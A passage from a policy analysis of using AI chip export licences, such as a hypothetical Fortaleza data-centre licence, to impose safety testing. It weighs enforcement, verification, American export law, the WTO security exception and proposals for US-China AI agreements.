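Outside testing raises a different problem, because the operator holds the licence but its tenants build the models. The operator would have to require testing in its rental contracts. A tenant could still train a model in Fortaleza, copy the weights to another country and release the model there untested. To prevent that, the operator could hold the weights until the laboratory had finished its tests. Blocking the transfer of such large files is easy enough, but many developers would rather rent elsewhere than accept that condition.

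If the operator breaks a condition after the second batch, BIS can withhold the other 25,000 chips. If it does so after the fourth, BIS can refuse future chips, restrict American parts and software, fine the operator or put it on the Entity List. At $40,000 a chip, the order is worth $2 billion, and the largest civil fine would be $4 billion. BIS would struggle to collect a fine that large unless the operator had property in the United States or badly needed American suppliers.

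The operator would keep the 50,000 chips it already has. Belfield expects the threat to future supplies to remain strong because leading chips soon become outdated. That is true for a developer trying to train the world's best model, but an operator that uses its chips to answer users' questions can earn money from older ones for years and would have less to fear.

An off-switch would give BIS more power over chips already delivered. Under one proposal that Ansari describes, a chip would drop to 1 per cent of its speed when its licence expired, leaving the site's 50,000 chips with the capacity of 500. The slowdown would also cut off every hospital or bank that rented capacity there, so Brazil would have good reason to refuse such chips from the start. Putting the same duties in Brazilian law would be better, because a local regulator could then punish one tenant without shutting down the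 rest. Belfield and O'Keefe both rely on national law for this.

### The argument behind the proposals

The Fortaleza licence and the larger agreements depend on the same five claims:

1. The countries that control the supply of chips will keep that control long enough.
2. Someone can check whether buyers comply.
3. The law permits these conditions.
4. Buyers will accept the rules instead of doing without the chips.
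5. The rules also bind the state that imposes them.

The best evidence for lasting control is the small number of suppliers. According to Belfield, each dual-use good that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. However, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, citing smuggling, algorithms that need less computing power, and the growing importance of how widely a country uses AI.

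Better algorithms weaken rules meant to stop a particular ability from spreading more than they weaken rules for leading developers. As long as the strongest models come from the largest training runs, whoever supplies the chips can set terms for the leading developers. But once one model can help to design a dangerous virus, later developers will reach the same ability with fewer chips, and eventually with too few for any rule to cover. They can also adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing power of the original training. A rule based on chips can therefore delay the spread of a particular ability but not prevent it permanently.

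Chatham House recommends several layers of control: limits on training, restrictions on who may use a model and for what, and identity checks on cloud customers. All three together would be harder for an adversary to evade than any one alone. But allied countries would all have to adopt the same layers, or customers would move to wherever one was missing. The layers also burden allies more than chip controls do, because officials can end access to a model overnight, as they did with Fable.

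The strongest objection to the claim about checking is that developers might stop using large data centres. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and joined by ordinary internet connections. Kimi K3 has 280 times as many parameters, so these methods are still far from producing leading models. An agreement could reasonably begin with the largest sites, which power records can still reveal, but it would need new ways of checking if distributed training caught up.

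### What American law permits

Supporters of these proposals could cite the policy statement in the U.S. Code, which lists "to carry out obligations and commitments under international agreements and arrangements" as a purpose of export controls, separate from foreign policy in general. If the United States signed a Secure Chips Agreement, BIS could enforce its terms as an American commitment. Without one, BIS would have to argue that safety testing in Fortaleza was necessary to significantly further American foreign policy.

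The same statement also contains obstacles. Besides its cautions about necessity and acting alone, it directs officials to avoid harming American technological leadership and allows the government to use its powers only "in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the list. Hardly any control could serve every objective, so officials presumably read this as a duty to weigh them all. A buyer would have little chance to test that reading in court. ECRA probably leaves room for safety conditions, especially under an agreement, and less room for labour conditions.

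### The WTO security exception

World Trade Organization rules generally forbid bans and quotas on exports, and require each member to treat all others equally. China complained in December 2022 that the American chip controls break both rules, though no panel has yet heard the case. In *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Jaffe (2026) calls the controls' legality "a surprisingly close call".

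The United States relies on Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in certain circumstances. Those that could apply to chips are trade that supplies a military establishment and measures taken in war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States says the chips would help modernise China's armed forces, while China says they are mainly for civilian use, according to *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*.

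Countries were already disputing the scope of GATT's security exception in 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls. It argued that the exception covered war materials, not everything that might add to a country's "war potential". The other members rejected the complaint without settling the question, which panels have since answered in more detail.

| Case | What the panel decided |
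|---|---|
| Russia, 2019: blocked Ukrainian goods in transit | An emergency existed, and the measures were plausible as protection. Russia won. |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020: measures against a Qatari broadcaster | An emergency existed. It excused the obstacles to Qatari lawsuits, but not the failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster. |
| United States, 2022: metal tariffs and labels on Hong Kong goods | The exception did not excuse the measures. The United States lost. |

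Under these rulings, a panel decides for itself whether there is an emergency. It mostly leaves the government to judge what its security requires, but the government must act in good faith, and its measure must have some plausible connection to the emergency.

The United States has no emergency in its relations with Brazil, so it would have to argue that tensions with China amount to one and that chips in Fortaleza could end up serving Chinese military users. That argument supports the security conditions and perhaps the requirement to give notice of large training runs. It would be much weaker for a condition on data labellers' pay, which has as little to do with Chinese military power as the Saudi piracy had to do with Saudi security.

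The United States could defend labour standards under Article XX, which allows some measures that protect public morals or human health. But the article forbids arbitrary discrimination between countries, and Brazil would object that a developer in Fortaleza must meet a standard that a developer in Texas can ignore.

The American government denies that WTO panels may review security claims. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) quotes the government's March 2026 proposal, under which a panel would only note that a member had invoked the exception. The Biden administration had made a similar proposal but emphasised that a country harmed by a security measure could still seek compensation through a claim that doesn't call the measure illegal. Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* reports that most members, and every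 panel to consider the question, have rejected the American view.

For now, a ruling against Washington would have little direct effect. The WTO's appeals body has lacked enough judges to hear cases since 2019, so a government that loses can leave the case unresolved by appealing. The law has more effect on how other countries see the rule. South Centre's *The IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026), from an organisation of developing countries, warns that a self-judged exception would protect only members with the geopolitical weight to use it. Brazil could also call its own restrictions a security matter, but it has no chip industry it could use to pressure the United States into accepting them.

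### Whether buyers accept the rules

The cost of compliance is unlikely to drive the Fortaleza company away. If audits, tests and extra staff cost $20 million a year, that would be 1 per cent of what it paid for the chips. Some governments have also been willing to join American arrangements, though joining a framework is easier than letting foreigners inspect a data centre. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) points out that Israel and Qatar, which have no diplomatic relations, joined the same American-led framework on AI within 48 hours of each other in January 2026.

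Buyers have good reason to worry that the terms will change. Since January 2025 Washington has announced a worldwide system of caps on chip exports, abandoned it, and later required licences for exports to Brazil and four other countries. Turkel's *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* mentions concerns about the caps even from close allies, the NATO members Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania. Chatham House advises such countries to spread their digital infrastructure among like-minded states, because they can't be sure of American policy.

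A country that refuses the terms can keep using older chips or download a Chinese model, which the chip conditions would not require anyone to test. Terms that are too harsh could therefore leave more people using models that nobody outside the developer has checked. CNAS (2025) recommends the gentler approach of offering countries useful American AI applications, so that they feel less need for leading computing power of their own.

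Other governments may object to the source of the rules more than to their content. India never joined the NPT, which it considers discriminatory because the treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Belfield admits that a chip agreement could attract the same criticism, and expects that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia would resent losing access. O'Keefe proposes that the countries meant to receive benefits should lead in defining those benefits and help write the whole agreement. That would be slow, but national governments would do most of the enforcement, and they are more likely to enforce rules they helped write.

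### Whether the rule binds its maker

The proposals are weakest at governing AI development within the United States. ECRA gives the president power over exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. It also covers Americans' activities anywhere that relate to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and foreign military, security and intelligence services. If a developer in Texas trains a model on chips in Virginia for American customers, it exports nothing. BIS could therefore require the Fortaleza tenants to test their models while this American competitor did no testing.

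BIS might claim that the law covers releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons. It read the same power broadly in October 2022, when it restricted Americans' work for Chinese chip factories. But even a broad reading would cover support for actual weapons, and would not create a general duty to test models. The order against Fable changed an American company's safeguards, but it would not have applied to a developer that served only verified Americans and employed no foreigners.

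BIS could reach some American companies indirectly. If Microsoft applied to send chips to its own data centre in Brazil, BIS could make the licence depend on how Microsoft tested its models at home. The Diffusion Rule's limits on where American companies put their chips worked roughly this way. A developer that sent no chips abroad would not be subject to such conditions.

Belfield's design avoids the problem only if the United States regulates its own developers first. When Belfield wrote, developers had a duty to report safety tests, but President Trump has since revoked it, and federal testing is now voluntary. Several states have AI safety laws, and Congress could pass a binding national one. Until it does, a foreign buyer can fairly describe an American licence condition on safety as a burden on competitors.

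A rule that binds only importers would also leave a serious safety gap. Most of the world's new AI computing power goes to the United States, so the rule would not cover most of the largest training runs. O'Keefe sees a related danger that, under any agreement, governments will enforce the rules less strictly against companies they regard as national champions, and even less strictly against AI they develop themselves.

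In principle, Taiwan and the Netherlands could hold the United States to its promises by threatening to withhold chips or the machines that make them. O'Keefe suggests formal procedures to check powerful members that act alone. But Taiwan relies on American military support, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, needs American parts, so neither government could easily threaten to stop supplies if a laboratory in California skipped a test. An agreement could at least send the same inspectors to Virginia and to Fortaleza, Brazil, and publish their findings from both.

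Some writers would rather begin with an agreement between the United States and China. MacCarthy (2026) proposes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that a neutral body set standards on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and that approved auditors test every model against them. American cloud companies and download sites would have to check that foreign open models were certified before offering them. China might adopt a similar system or use the American one. The two governments could start by exchanging information about risks, without expecting to agree on anything more.

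This plan uses access to customers as leverage, much as the EU's AI Act does, so it would not depend on who makes the best chips. It would apply to American and Chinese models alike. MacCarthy adds that other countries will not give up Chinese models as long as American ones might "vanish overnight". AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* cites the Cold War as a precedent because the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements while competing in nearly everything else.

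The precedent of Cold War arms control is encouraging about whether rivals can reach an agreement, but less so about how they would verify compliance. The Soviet government long refused inspections on its territory, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence that each side could gather itself. A satellite can find a data centre and help to estimate its power use, but checking whether and how well a developer had tested its latest model would require each government to let outsiders in.
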